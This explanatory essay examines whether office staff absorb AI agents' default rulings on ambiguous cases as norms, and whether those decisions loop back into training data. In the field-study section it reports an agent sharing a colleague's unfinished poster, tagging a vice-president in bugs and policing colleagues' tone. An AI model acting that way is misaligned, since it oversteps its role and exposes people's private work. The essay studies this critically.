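# Learning Workplace Norms from AI Agents, and the Loop Back into Training Data

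## What it means to learn a norm from an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step work and makes decisions on its own, often alongside human staff. Some of those decisions involve cases that an organisation's written rules don't settle. Researchers in sociology, psychology and cultural evolution have begun to ask how watching an agent decide such cases affects people. These people may start to decide the same way, come to see that as normal and pass it on to others. Records of their decisions may then help to train later AI models, and over time both people and models may settle on the agents' original answers.

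A fictional retailer accepts returns for thirty days and later claims "at discretion". Its three offices handle similar claims, but one approves 80 per cent of the late ones, another 40 per cent and the third 30 per cent. None of them has broken a rule, because a late claim is an *ambiguous case*, one that the written rules do not settle and on which competent staff could reasonably differ. A *ruling* is how a person or an agent decides one such case. The retailer then installs an agent in all three offices without telling it how lenient to be, and the agent approves 90 per cent of late claims. Approval is its *default*, the ruling it tends to give when nobody has told it how to decide that kind of case.

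Suppose that a year later all three offices approve about 90 per cent of claims. If they handle equal numbers, the company-wide rate has risen from 50 per cent to about 90, and the 50-point gap between the most and least generous offices has closed. The gap could have closed without any change in the total number of approvals if all three offices had moved to 50 per cent.

The same figures could have several causes. The agent may now close most claims without a clerk. Clerks may approve its suggestions without reading them. Head office may have sent a memo. Or the clerks may have come to think that approving late claims is how their office does things. They have learned a norm from the agent only in this last case.

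Definitions of an agent vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals, and lists four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. The refund agent uses all four when it reads the claim and the order history, works out which checks to run, keeps notes and issues the payment. Workplace researchers sometimes use a broader definition. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, and counted any system whose outputs suggest, decide or direct work, including software for loan approvals and shift schedules. This breadth matters when weighing evidence, because a clerk can ask a language-model agent for its reasons, whereas the bankers in that study complained that their system gave them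 none.

The agent's leniency must arise somewhere in the stages of its making, and human decisions could re-enter through the same stages. Developers first collect, clean and curate data, which for the leading models means an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns from this material, mostly by predicting text. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour with examples, ratings and written principles. At deployment, a company such as the retailer gives the model tools, instructions and access to its claims queue. Monitoring and updates continue after deployment. The stages often overlap, and different developers sometimes carry out different ones. A record of refund decisions could therefore reach a later model as ordinary text in pretraining, or as examples and ratings in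 post-training, and a retailer that only rents the model may know little about either.

### Norms, habits and tools

People use "norm" to mean both what most of them do and what they think they ought to do. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gave a definition exact enough to test. It uses a rule R, such as "approve a late claim unless something looks dishonest"; a type of situation S, such as late claims under the discretion clause; and a population P, such as the clerks of one office. R is a social norm for S in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions.

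- *Contingency.* The clerk knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
- *Conditional preference.* She prefers to follow R in those situations, provided that (a) she believes enough of her colleagues follow it, and (b) she believes enough of them expect her to follow it. For some people (b) has to be stronger: they must also believe that those colleagues want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

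Bicchieri calls the beliefs in (a) *empirical expectations* and those in (b) *normative expectations*. The clerk's preference depends on both. If she came to think that her colleagues refused late claims, or did not care what she did, she would no longer want to approve them. A norm can exist while nobody acts on it, since the definition requires only that there be people who would follow the rule if their expectations were met. Clerks differ in how many colleagues they count as "enough".

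Clerks don't have to run through these conditions in their heads to follow a norm. Bicchieri offers the definition as a rational reconstruction and stresses that people often follow norms automatically, in response to cues from the situation, and notice their underlying beliefs only when something goes against those beliefs.

A norm belongs to a population, so one of the retailer's offices can have it while another lacks it. An approval rate alone doesn't show whether an office has a norm. The offices at 40 and 30 per cent may share a norm and apply it slightly differently. The office at 80 per cent may have no norm, and its rate may be high because each of its dozen clerks dislikes arguing with customers.

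The quickest way to tell a social norm from a habit or a convention is to ask what would make a clerk stop following it. She will keep a habit whatever her colleagues do, just as people brush their teeth every morning whether or not they expect others to, to use Bicchieri's example. A convention does depend on what others do, but nobody is tempted to break it. If the office files late returns under code 7, a clerk who uses code 9 only makes trouble for herself. Bicchieri reserves "social norm" for mixed-motive situations, in which interests partly conflict but a shared rule would still leave everyone better off. Late refunds fit that well enough. A clerk with an angry customer on the line wants to approve the refund, a clerk with a monthly payout target wants to refuse it, and everyone suffers once customers learn to ring back until they reach the lenient one.

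A norm also differs from a written policy, which is formal and which head office can change with an email. People enforce norms through informal sanctions, from gossip to ostracism, and no office can repeal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites work by Ryan Muldoon on the difficulty of deliberately changing a social norm.

*Reliance* means following an agent's output while it is available, without any lasting change in one's own judgement. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust and from authority. Employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting that it should determine what they do. A high rate of agreement with the agent could reflect reliance, trust or authority.

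The standard definition of social learning, which *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies to machines, covers learning by observing other individuals or their products. A clerk can therefore learn from an AI agent just by reading the cases it has closed, without ever watching it work. But the expectations that make up a norm are about people, and her prediction of how the software will handle a late claim is not a belief about her colleagues.

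It can easily become one, though. Bicchieri points out that people sometimes infer conformity from its visible consequences, and are wrong when something else produced them. A clerk who sees that nine in ten of last month's claims were approved may conclude that her colleagues have become lenient, even if none of them has and the agent closed the files. If she then approves claims to fit in, and the next clerk sees her rulings and does the same, the office acquires a real norm based on a mistake, even if nobody there thinks it is a good one. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for the general condition in which each person privately dissents, mistakes everyone else's conformity for conviction, and conforms.

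### Four tests

These distinctions suggest four tests of whether a clerk has learned a norm from the agent.

1. She rules the same way when she works unaided.
2. She expects her colleagues to rule that way.
3. She disapproves when one of them does not.
4. She teaches it to newcomers.

A person who rules the same way without the agent's help shows *internalisation*, a change in their own judgement, rather than reliance on the agent. The questions about expectation and disapproval come from the two halves of Bicchieri's conditional preference. Teaching is not part of her definition, but it belongs here because people seldom teach a recruit what they regard as a private quirk, and because the worry about agents concerns practices that outlast their first learners.

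A researcher could run all four with modest resources. She could withhold the agent for a batch of claims, ask each clerk to predict how colleagues would rule on the same batch, and read the hand-over notes that clerks write for new staff. To measure disapproval, she would need to ask two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a personal normative belief (late claims ought to go through) from a normative expectation (my colleagues think they ought to), and notes that often only the latter affects behaviour. The researcher should therefore ask each clerk what she would think of a colleague who refused a late claim, and what she believes the office would think of her if she did.

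Philosophers disagree about which answer matters more. According to the same encyclopedia article, Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors hold that a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members personally favour it and a significant proportion know this. If everyone in an office privately finds 90 per cent too generous but believes the others want it, the office has a norm by Bicchieri's definition but not by theirs. Bicchieri's definition suits the present question better because it allows a default to become a norm in an office even if the people there don't personally favour it.

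The tests also need a baseline. Clerks in the 80 per cent office might have passed all four before the agent arrived, so their generosity afterwards would prove very little. The offices at 40 and 30 per cent are the informative cases.

A clerk in the 40 per cent office might click "accept" on whatever the agent proposes because it saves time. If she goes back to refusing most late claims when the agent is switched off, she has learned no norm about refunds. Lee and colleagues found something similar at a restaurant chain with automated scheduling. A crew member told them that staff follow the system for a while after someone comes in to check, but eventually go back to doing as they like.

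Another interviewee, a director of recruiting, said the system's recommendation had become his team's starting point, and anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the others. Departing from it, he said, "feels like the decision that needs defending". People in the team hold both expectations, with a mild sanction for deviation, so the team does seem to have a norm. But the norm is to follow the recommendation, whichever candidate it favours. The refund office could acquire a norm of deference like this one, or a norm of approving late claims. If an update cut the agent's approval rate for late claims to 20 per cent, an office with a norm of deference would follow it down, while an office that had learned to approve late claims would stay near 90 per cent and start overruling the agent. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each norm is, and the study did not measure whether anyone's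 own judgement had changed. The interviews do show that a researcher cannot tell which norm she has found from disapproval of deviation alone.

The other hard case is a clerk whom the agent's reasons persuade. The agent explains in its notes that most late claims follow late deliveries, and that refusing a customer costs the shop more than a refund. She checks that this is true and from then on approves such claims, with or without the agent, so she passes the unaided test. She may well criticise colleagues who refuse and teach her reasoning to recruits. But she says she would go on approving the claims even if the whole office went back to refusing them. Her preference is unconditional, which in Bicchieri's scheme puts it with moral rules and personal convictions. She has learned something from the agent, possibly something worth knowing, but it is not yet a norm. It could become one if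 enough colleagues followed her and came to expect the same of each other, some of them without ever having heard the reasons. The four tests therefore need a further question about what the clerk would do if everyone else changed.

### The worry, premise by premise

The concern about agents and workplace norms is an argument with seven premises.

1. Agents settle ambiguous cases in a steady way.
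2. Staff copy them.
3. The change lasts when the agent is absent.
4. It spreads to colleagues and newcomers, and people come to expect it of one another.
5. The resulting decisions reach later models.
6. People and models settle on the agents' defaults.
7. This is bad.

Six of these are factual and the last is a value judgement. Some writers add the lock-in hypothesis, that the end state would be very hard to leave. No known study has followed the whole sequence in a workplace, so the existing evidence covers only parts of it.

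If each of the six factual premises had a four-in-five chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be about 26 per cent. This slightly understates the chance of a loop, because a loop can also form without the clerks learning a norm. A clerk can click "accept" without changing her judgement or anyone's expectations, and her approvals still go into the claims database under her name. A model that later trains on that database learns a 90 per cent approval rate from what look like human decisions but are in substance an earlier model's output. This loop is easier to break than one in which the clerks have learned a norm, because the company could filter out the claims on which an agent had advised. Clerks who had learned the norm would keep approving 90 per cent of claims without an agent, and the filter would not remove those decisions.

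Parts of this argument are already in print, and Brinkmann and colleagues published the broadest version in 2023. They argue that culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection, and that intelligent machines now affect all three by producing new practices, passing practices on and influencing which ones people keep. They treat chatbots as cultural models, which people learn from as they would from a teacher or a skilled colleague. They think it inevitable that future AI models will train on a mixture of human and machine content. They also warn that market forces could leave a few dominant AI models, whose feedback loops would reduce cultural diversity.

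That covers copying, the return of data and convergence, at the scale of whole cultures and largely as conjecture. The same article also describes the opposite danger, in which personalised models confirm each user's existing views and people drift apart. Its best-documented case of people learning from a machine is the board game Go, where the quality of professional play barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of the program's moves, but they also began to play moves that matched neither earlier human practice nor the program's own. Go players find out which borrowed moves are worth keeping because bad moves lose games, whereas a clerk who uses discretion to approve or refuse a late refund claim gets no such feedback.

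*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) imagines the scenario closest to an office. In a welfare administration, agents check claims, approve benefits and look for fraud, while citizens use their own agents to apply. One authority's agent labels an applicant "high risk", and other authorities receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as a fact about the person. A reduced number of human supervisors handle appeals and anomalies. Because they have too many cases and too little money, they rely on the agents' judgements, and their working norms shift from deliberating over individual cases towards efficiency and consistency. The paper expects the agents to gradually absorb those norms, so that human oversight strengthens the tendencies it was meant to correct.

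The paper presents this as a scenario. It reports no known use so far of interacting agents of this kind in welfare, and extrapolates from simpler systems such as SyRI, a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud that concentrated on poor neighbourhoods. The scenario leaves two gaps: the supervisors learn a norm about how much care to take, not a ruling on a type of claim, and the step from staff norms back to the agents rests on "continuous human-agent interaction", without identifying the data that would carry it. The paper's point about agreement between systems applies directly to the retailer. When several authorities reach the same verdict because they share data, architecture and scoring criteria, their agreement confirms nothing. Likewise, three offices that all approve 90 per cent under one agent are not three independent opinions that 90 is right.

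*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with a definite path back into training, though for manners rather than rulings. People who get used to giving curt orders to a compliant chatbot may carry the habit into their dealings with other people, an effect the paper calls *norm leakage*. Users also rate chatbots' answers, developers train on the ratings, and the training rewards more compliance. In the clearest experiment the paper cites, participants worked with the same GPT-4 model, labelled either as "AI" or as a person named "Alex". Those who thought they had dealt with an AI later judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the studies had 1,261 participants in total). Gu, Chen and colleagues say that nobody knows how long such effects last, or how large they are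 outside the laboratory.

Yasseri and colleagues discuss norm leakage and add the most important caution for the whole argument. Behaviour that persists after an encounter with a machine is evidence of carry-over, but it does not establish that a practice has become an institution. A stable social norm also requires shared expectations and reinforcement across many interactions. They treat whether carry-over develops into such a norm as an open empirical question, and call for studies that follow people from repeated encounters with AI into their later relationships and their organisations' routines.

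In the retailer example, an office that still approves 90 per cent a month after the agent has gone has shown carry-over, but whether it has a norm also depends on what the clerks believe about one another. Those beliefs may differ. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) reports a deployment in which researchers placed an agent in working teams. Participants had no settled understanding of what it was, how it should behave or where it stood in the hierarchy, and each negotiated these things alone. The same behaviour from the agent built rapport with some participants and immediately put others off. In an office like that, the agent could change a dozen clerks, each privately, without creating a norm about late refunds.

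## How agents settle cases the rules leave open

The first premise is that agents settle ambiguous cases consistently. Clerks can learn from an agent's rulings only if those rulings form a pattern, and three offices will drift towards the same practice only if they all see the same pattern. The pattern need not be perfect, since an agent that approves nine in ten late claims and chooses the exceptions more or less at random still gives people around it a clear idea of what usually happens.

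### Where a default comes from

When the retailer's instructions don't cover a late claim, the agent has to decide from its training, or from what it finds in the claim and the files it can open. Its pretraining text includes shops, customers and advice columnists arguing about refunds. In post-training, raters may have preferred generous replies to curt ones, and the developer's written principles may have strengthened or weakened that preference.

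It is hard to tell which of these produced a given default. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, though they studied prose and not decisions. They wanted to know at which stage of training language models' answers to open-ended questions begin to resemble one another far more than the questions require.

They started with four open models whose makers have released versions from each stage of post-training. They asked each version 100 open-ended questions 50 times each and scored how similar the answers to each question were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. After the first stage, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers, most questions already scored above 0.7, and the answers read like paraphrases of one another. The later stages, in which developers train on ranked answers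 and reward correct ones, raised the scores only slightly. Nearly the same questions had the most uniform answers after the first stage and at the end.

Next they took Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, and taught it to follow instructions with 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics, yet the model clearly favoured certain images for four of them. They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured most, the image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers, compared with 1 to 12 per cent when it used the sixth-ranked image. The model did not learn deliberately odd food metaphors ("Time is a sandwich") from one example, but five to seven copies were enough to teach it an odd metaphor for time.

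The final experiment used no post-training and only opened the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, 87 per cent of Llama's metaphors for time were rivers, while without it the images ranged from rubber bands to worms.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training brings out and strengthens preferences that a model already has from pretraining. They tested metaphors on five topics, ran the training experiments on one small model, and used far fewer examples than a commercial developer would. They did not analyse the pretraining text in depth, and in a preliminary check, an image's frequency in that text didn't by itself predict whether it became a favourite. Nobody loses anything when a model picks one metaphor over another, whereas a refund has reasons for and against it, and a developer may deliberately train a model on such judgements. The study makes it plausible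 that a leaning towards approval could exist before the developer or the retailer has made any decision about refunds, but it doesn't show that such a leaning exists.

### What the developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the business that builds an application on the model (here the retailer), and then those of the user. Guidelines come last, and a model may set them aside when the context suggests that it should. The root rules cover nothing like late refunds, so a retailer that writes "refuse claims after day thirty" will normally get refusals.

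OpenAI also explains why it writes defaults for requests that nobody has given guidance on. It argues that working out how to handle each one from general principles, though possible in theory, is too much for a model to do on the fly and makes its behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI is therefore aiming for consistency here, which most customers would want too. A retailer, for example, would be unlikely to pay for an agent that approved a claim one day and refused an identical one the next.

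The October 2026 version of the Model Spec leaves more to the model's judgement. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update removes much of the detailed style guidance and adds a default on following relevant social norms and a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. An agent that did this well would notice that one office is strict about late claims and another is generous, and act accordingly.

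In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions. By his summary, the new guidance is that a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the likely meanings if it can, ask for clarification where needed, or offer a safer alternative. He also quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If he is right, the written principles help least with ambiguous cases, and the earlier layers of training have more influence there.

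This guidance is also hard to apply to refunds because it deals mainly with unclear instructions. The retailer's instruction to process the claims may be clear, but it doesn't settle whether a given customer, with her excuse, should get her money back. The agent could ask a clerk, and probably should for a rare or expensive claim. But an agent that asks about every late claim saves the clerks very little work, so the employer has a reason to discourage it from asking.

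Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a different approach in the constitution it published on 21 January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe an 84-page document, addressed chiefly to Claude, in which the company tries to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's focus on character. When a business's instructions don't cover a case, Anthropic asks Claude to lean towards being helpful within the spirit of those instructions. That still leaves much undecided about a late refund claim, because approving it helps the customer and refusing it may help the shop.

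Anthropic's constitution lists, among the differences between Claude and a human professional, how many people Claude deals with and that all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set in training). The copies' choices are therefore highly correlated, and consistent mistakes compound. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the value it calls human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

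Guidance like this is easiest to apply in a conversation, where a model can present both sides or withhold its opinion. A refund agent, however, has to approve or refuse each claim, and it doesn't know which clerks will later read the file and infer how the office handles such cases. An agent could respect the autonomy of everyone it talks to and still leave behind thousands of closed cases decided the same way.

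Published principles describe how a company intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its deployed models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. An employer who wants to know how an agent treats late claims will learn more by testing it on some than by reading either company's document.

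### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

Anthropic's point about correlation is the main reason to treat an agent differently from an influential colleague, and some simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Take one kind of borderline claim, before anyone knows how it will turn out, and suppose that each decision-maker is as likely to approve it as to refuse it. If *n* of them decide, and *r* is the correlation between any two, the standard deviation of the overall approval rate, in percentage points, is

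50 × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*).

For 1,000 clerks who decide independently, *r* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.6 points. The approval rate will almost certainly fall between 45 and 55 per cent, because one clerk's leniency offsets another's strictness. For 1,000 copies of one model with a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is about 45 points. The rate will probably end up near one extreme, and nobody can predict which. A group of *n* is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent opinions, which is about 1.25 for the copies.

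Real clerks' decisions are correlated because they share training, managers and gossip, which is how the retailer came to have one lenient office and two strict ones. A correlation of 0.1 across all 1,000 clerks would still leave the equivalent of about ten independent opinions. The figures 0.1 and 0.8 are invented for illustration, since none of the studies described here has measured the correlation for refunds or similar decisions.

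Copies of a model do not always give the same answer to the same question, because developers usually build some randomness into the choice of each word. Fortier and colleagues left that randomness on when they collected their 50 answers per question, and the answers were still near-paraphrases. This similarity is poor evidence that copies would agree on rulings. Fifty differently worded approvals are all the same ruling, but a letter granting a refund and a letter refusing one can share almost every word, so answers could score as highly similar even when the decisions are completely split.

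Convergence would extend beyond one supplier's customers only if models from different developers agreed with each other. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that answers converged both within single models and between different ones. Fortier and colleagues took their hundred questions from that paper. Results from the metaphor experiments were more mixed. With the helpful opening, three models from different developers all favoured "shadow" as an image of doubt and "bridge" as an image of language. For time, Llama favoured a river, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 favoured a thief.

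This evidence is still about prose. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025) comes closer to decisions. The researchers gave twelve leading models from four developers scenarios in which a model has to favour one legitimate principle over another, and found more than 70,000 in which the responses diverged significantly. They built the scenarios to provoke conflict, so the total doesn't measure how often the models would disagree about an ordinary late refund. It does suggest that models that use the same metaphors can still differ when values conflict, as they do in many ambiguous cases. Two retailers with different suppliers might therefore have different defaults, while three offices of one retailer would share the same default.

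### Whether agents learn the local norm

An agent that adapted to each office would approve 80 per cent of late claims in the first and 30 per cent in the last. Clerks who copied it would be repeating their own office's existing practice, so the three offices would not become more alike. The premise therefore also depends on how well agents pick up unwritten local rules.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in a simulated grid world. A newcomer controlled by a language model enters a café, shop or similar place where six to ten characters share the space, and has to complete errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The place also has a hidden rule, such as closing off one zone, requiring people to queue in a zigzag or reserving certain seats for one group. Nothing physically stops the newcomer from breaking the rule, but a red X appears for one step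 on anyone who does. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't succeed just by knowing how cafés usually work.

The newcomer watches and acts for 200 steps while writing down its best guess at the rule. The researchers then freeze that guess and test it with new starting positions and new errands. An episode counts as a success if the newcomer finishes the errands without a single violation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. The smaller open models hardly ever succeeded. The human score was 88 per cent, based on the best attempt at each of 25 rules. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but it probably overstates how well the average person would do.

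The models had difficulty working out the rule from others' conduct. The errands themselves were not the problem, since Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals if violations are ignored. Following rules was not the main problem either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule. The models' guesses improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after they had seen someone else break it, and hardly at all after they had watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It then saw others break this imaginary rule 173 times without penalty, but revised its belief only when it was penalised itself.

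If agents in offices learn the same way, they will miss most of the evidence. In a strict office, the evidence of the norm is mainly ordinary compliance, such as hundreds of files that clerks closed with a refusal. Nobody visibly marks a lenient colleague as breaking the norm. Agents may not learn much from their own mistakes either, because customers seldom complain about refunds they didn't deserve.

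The result may not carry over to workplace agents. The researchers gave each model a permanent record of the violations it had observed, but only the last ten steps of everything else, so the models had less chance to learn from compliant behaviour. This can't explain why they learned more from their own violations than from those of others, since the record held both. A refund agent may have years of decisions in searchable text, which suits a language model better than figures moving around a grid, and it may copy precedents directly from those shared records. The large models also did so much better than the small ones that later models could well close the gap. Training specifically for the task has been less promising so far. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some rules and tested it on others from the same family. Its success rate rose from zero to only 13.7 per cent, and it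 still learned almost nothing from watching others.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* reports a field study that found similar trouble in real offices. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company worked with an assistant called Team Agent, which operated in their group chats and in their shared documents and could act without being asked. Each team had its own copy with a separate memory, and could give it custom instructions. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

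Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It quoted old notes in discussions, in one participant's words, "like it's the law of the land". One night it marked the differences between successive versions of a team's documents as contradictions, and several developers lost part of the next morning to its comments. It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. When a colleague asked how someone's unfinished poster was coming along, it posted a link to it. Every member of those teams would have known that old notes may be out of date, that vice-presidents don't fix bugs and that an unfinished poster stays private, but probably nobody had written any of this down.

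It did better when the structure of a conversation was enough to reveal the situation. It suggested a meeting when an exchange had dragged on, and moved two people who were monopolising a 1,500-person channel into a side thread. But it also offered to mediate in lively debates that didn't need it.

Sometimes the agent applied a standard of its own. After an engineering lead told it in a public channel to stop talking, it sent him a private message asking him to give such feedback privately in future. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group, and another participant thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour. A member of a different team was alarmed when the agent objected to the tone of a colleague's sarcastic joke. The agent's makers had designed it to give feedback on communication, so these reactions were at least partly intended, but they are still a small example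 of an agent applying a rule about how colleagues should treat each other.

One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, while a participant elsewhere insisted that "my teammates are humans". Others ranked it as a talkative intern or a failing apprentice, and people disliked it telling them what to do. That should limit its influence on norms, at least when it gives orders. Some also changed their habits because of it, for instance by moving sensitive hiring conversations to channels it couldn't see. The interviewees were mostly software engineers, chosen for their range of opinions, so the study can't show how common any of this is. Team Agent mostly coordinated work and did not rule on cases like refunds. The study adds to the grid-world result by showing that local memory and local instructions did not prevent such mistakes.

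### Instructions, wording and new models

Employers can tell an agent what to do, and both the ranking of instructions in the Model Spec and GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7 per cent suggest that a clear rule will usually prevail over a default. The first premise therefore fails for any kind of case that the employer has foreseen and described.

Local norms can be hard to describe. Clerks in the 40 per cent office may recognise the four claims in ten that deserve approval without being able to explain how. An agent told to approve 40 per cent would match the office's rate but quite possibly approve the wrong customers. Participants in the Team Agent study had the same difficulty with confidential information, and one pointed out that even engineers couldn't always tell what they should share beyond their own group. Instructions therefore leave fewer cases to the default, but cases they don't cover keep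 turning up. Head office could also send all three offices the same instruction, which would close the gap between them as effectively as a default would. The offices would then converge on a policy that the employer had at least chosen.

Another objection is that a model's answers depend on how someone words the question, so it may have no stable default to copy. The metaphor experiments partly support this. When Fortier and colleagues replaced the sample metaphors in a prompt with others about nature, the models' metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. But much of the wording given to a deployed agent stays fixed. The retailer writes one set of instructions, which applies to every late claim in every office. Customers' letters vary, and if the agent favours eloquent ones it will treat some people unfairly, but clerks looking back over a month would still see roughly the same approval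 rate. Sensitivity to wording matters more for comparisons between companies, because two retailers could rent the same model, phrase their instructions differently and unintentionally get different defaults.

The objection from turnover is harder to answer. Developers replace their models every few months, and a norm may need longer than that to form. OpenAI adjusted several defaults in its October 2026 update. In the metaphor study, Llama's favourite image sometimes changed between the pretrained version and the finished one, so even two models with the same pretraining can have different preferences. But Mowshowitz finds the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy and in practice, and successive models probably learn from much of the same text. A developer that likes a default can also restore it in each new model, and this possibility matters a great deal in the formal models of convergence.

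None of these studies compared how successive models ruled on the same ambiguous cases. A retailer could do this cheaply by setting aside a few hundred late claims, running them through each new model with the usual instructions before installing it, and comparing the results. If the approval rate stayed close to 90 per cent through three or four replacements, the clerks would have had as steady an example to copy as one very consistent colleague could give. They would have had no steady example if the rate went from 90 per cent to 55 and back to 80 within a year.

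## Why staff might copy an agent's rulings

The second premise is that if the agent approves nine in ten late claims, month after month and through several changes of model, the clerks around it will start to rule the same way. No known study has measured this for refunds or any similar office decision. But psychologists and anthropologists have long studied when and whom people copy, and a few recent experiments measure how far a machine's opinion moves people on questions with no settled answer.

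Much of the theory goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Working out what to do alone takes time and leads to mistakes. Copying can reduce both, but someone who copies at random picks up bad practices as easily as good ones, so evolution should favour people who copy selectively. Four rules of thumb recur in this literature: copy when uncertain, copy the majority, copy the successful and copy people with prestige. Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested several of these rules with computer tasks in *The Evolutionary Basis of Human Social Learning* (2012). Participants made more use of other people's choices when they lacked confidence, when the task was hard, and when many demonstrators agreed.

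### When nobody can see the right answer

People are more likely to copy others when a case is ambiguous. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who used an optical illusion in the 1930s. A still point of light in a completely dark room seems to wander, partly because of tiny eye movements, and the viewer has nothing to measure it against.

In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Sherif describes showing people the same light 100 times and asking how far it had moved. Each person working alone settled into their own range of estimates, for example around two inches or around seven. When Sherif put two or three people together and had them call out their estimates, their ranges converged into a shared one. Nobody had told them to agree, and the light never moved, so no group's range was correct.

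Sherif (1937) concluded that people are especially open to suggestion in indefinite, unstructured situations. *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* describes a woman whose estimates of how far a light moved followed those of a friend who was in on the experiment. When Sherif then told her that she was underestimating, her estimates grew at once and she adopted a new standard. She was uneasy throughout, and upset when she learned that the light had been still. Weeks later she refused to go back into the room.

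In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested conformity on a task with an obvious answer. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, and people working alone got this wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The other members of the group were actors, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 rounds. Participants went along with them on about 37 per cent of those rounds, though roughly a quarter of participants never did. They made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately, so they often agreed in public without being persuaded. People hardly ever gave way to a single actor, but they gave way to three almost as often as to a larger group. When one other person gave the correct answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level.

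Judging late refunds is more like judging Sherif's light than Asch's lines, which suggests that clerks could change their own standard and not just their public answers. The comparison is imperfect because Sherif's participants had never judged the light before. A clerk with ten years in the 40 per cent office has a firm idea of which excuses deserve a refund, so a case that is ambiguous under the written rules may not feel ambiguous to her. New clerks, and experienced clerks who meet an unfamiliar kind of claim, are more like Sherif's participants.

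The agent might also act like the ally in Asch's experiments. A clerk who privately thinks her strict colleagues are too harsh may find it easier to approve claims once the agent is approving them. She would then be acting on an opinion she already held, but someone looking only at the approval rate could not tell this from copying.

### One source that looks like a majority

Boyd and Richerson define a conformist learner, one who copies the majority, as someone who adopts the more common practice with a probability higher than its frequency. In their simplest model, the learner looks at three examples and does what most of them show. If a share *p* of all the examples are approvals, she approves with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is about 0.65 when *p* is 0.6 and about 0.35 when *p* is 0.4, so the rule increases the majority's share in both cases.

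A few months after the agent's arrival, the dozen clerks in the 40 per cent office have not changed their habits. The agent closes two thirds of the late claims and approves 90 per cent of those. A new clerk applies the rule of three to find out what is normal there, and her result depends on how she counts the agent.

| How she counts the agent | Approvals among her examples | Her own chance of approving |
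|---|---|---|
| Every closed file counts equally | 73% | 82% |
| The agent counts as one more colleague | 44% | 41% |
| Only people count | 40% | 35% |

The agent and the clerks each behave the same way in all three rows. She ends up far more lenient than her colleagues if she samples files, but stays close to the office's old practice if she samples colleagues, whether or not she counts the agent as a thirteenth.

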